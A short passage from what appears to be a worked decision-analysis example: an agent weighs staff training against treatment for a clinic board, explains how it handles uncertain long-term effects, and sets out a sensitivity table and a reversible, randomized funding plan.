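The ministry's records show that over eight years, migration and politics changed the yearly benefits of similar programmes by between −1 and +1 units on average. If that continued for 20 years, the total would be between −20 and +20 units, which is smaller than training's lead of 28. Beyond 20 years, the agent has no good reason to expect either a gain or a loss. It sets aside effects beyond that point, as bracketing recommends, and tells the board so instead of reporting them as zero. A board that cared most about avoiding the worst case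 could still reasonably prefer treatment.

The agent recommends training, and the board agrees. To keep the decision partly reversible, the clinic pays for the programme year by year and can return the remaining money to treatment. It also draws lots to decide which half of the staff trains first, so it can compare the two groups. The table shows what would change the choice if the other figures stayed the same.

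| Evidence | Current figure | Treatment is better if the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on five-year projections, with later years on the same curve | 67% | below 54% |
| Average weight on years 6 to 20 | 45%, from extending the curve | below 30% |
| Average benefit of similar programmes | 0 units a year, assumed | below −3 units a year |
| Migration and politics over 20 years | −1 to +1 units a year | below −1.4 units a year |

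The second row is the next to investigate, because most of the programme's value comes from years for which the clinic has no results. If a follow-up of programmes that began 10 to 20 years ago showed that most trained workers had left and the benefits had ended as a result, the clinic should stop the training and spend the remaining money on treatment.
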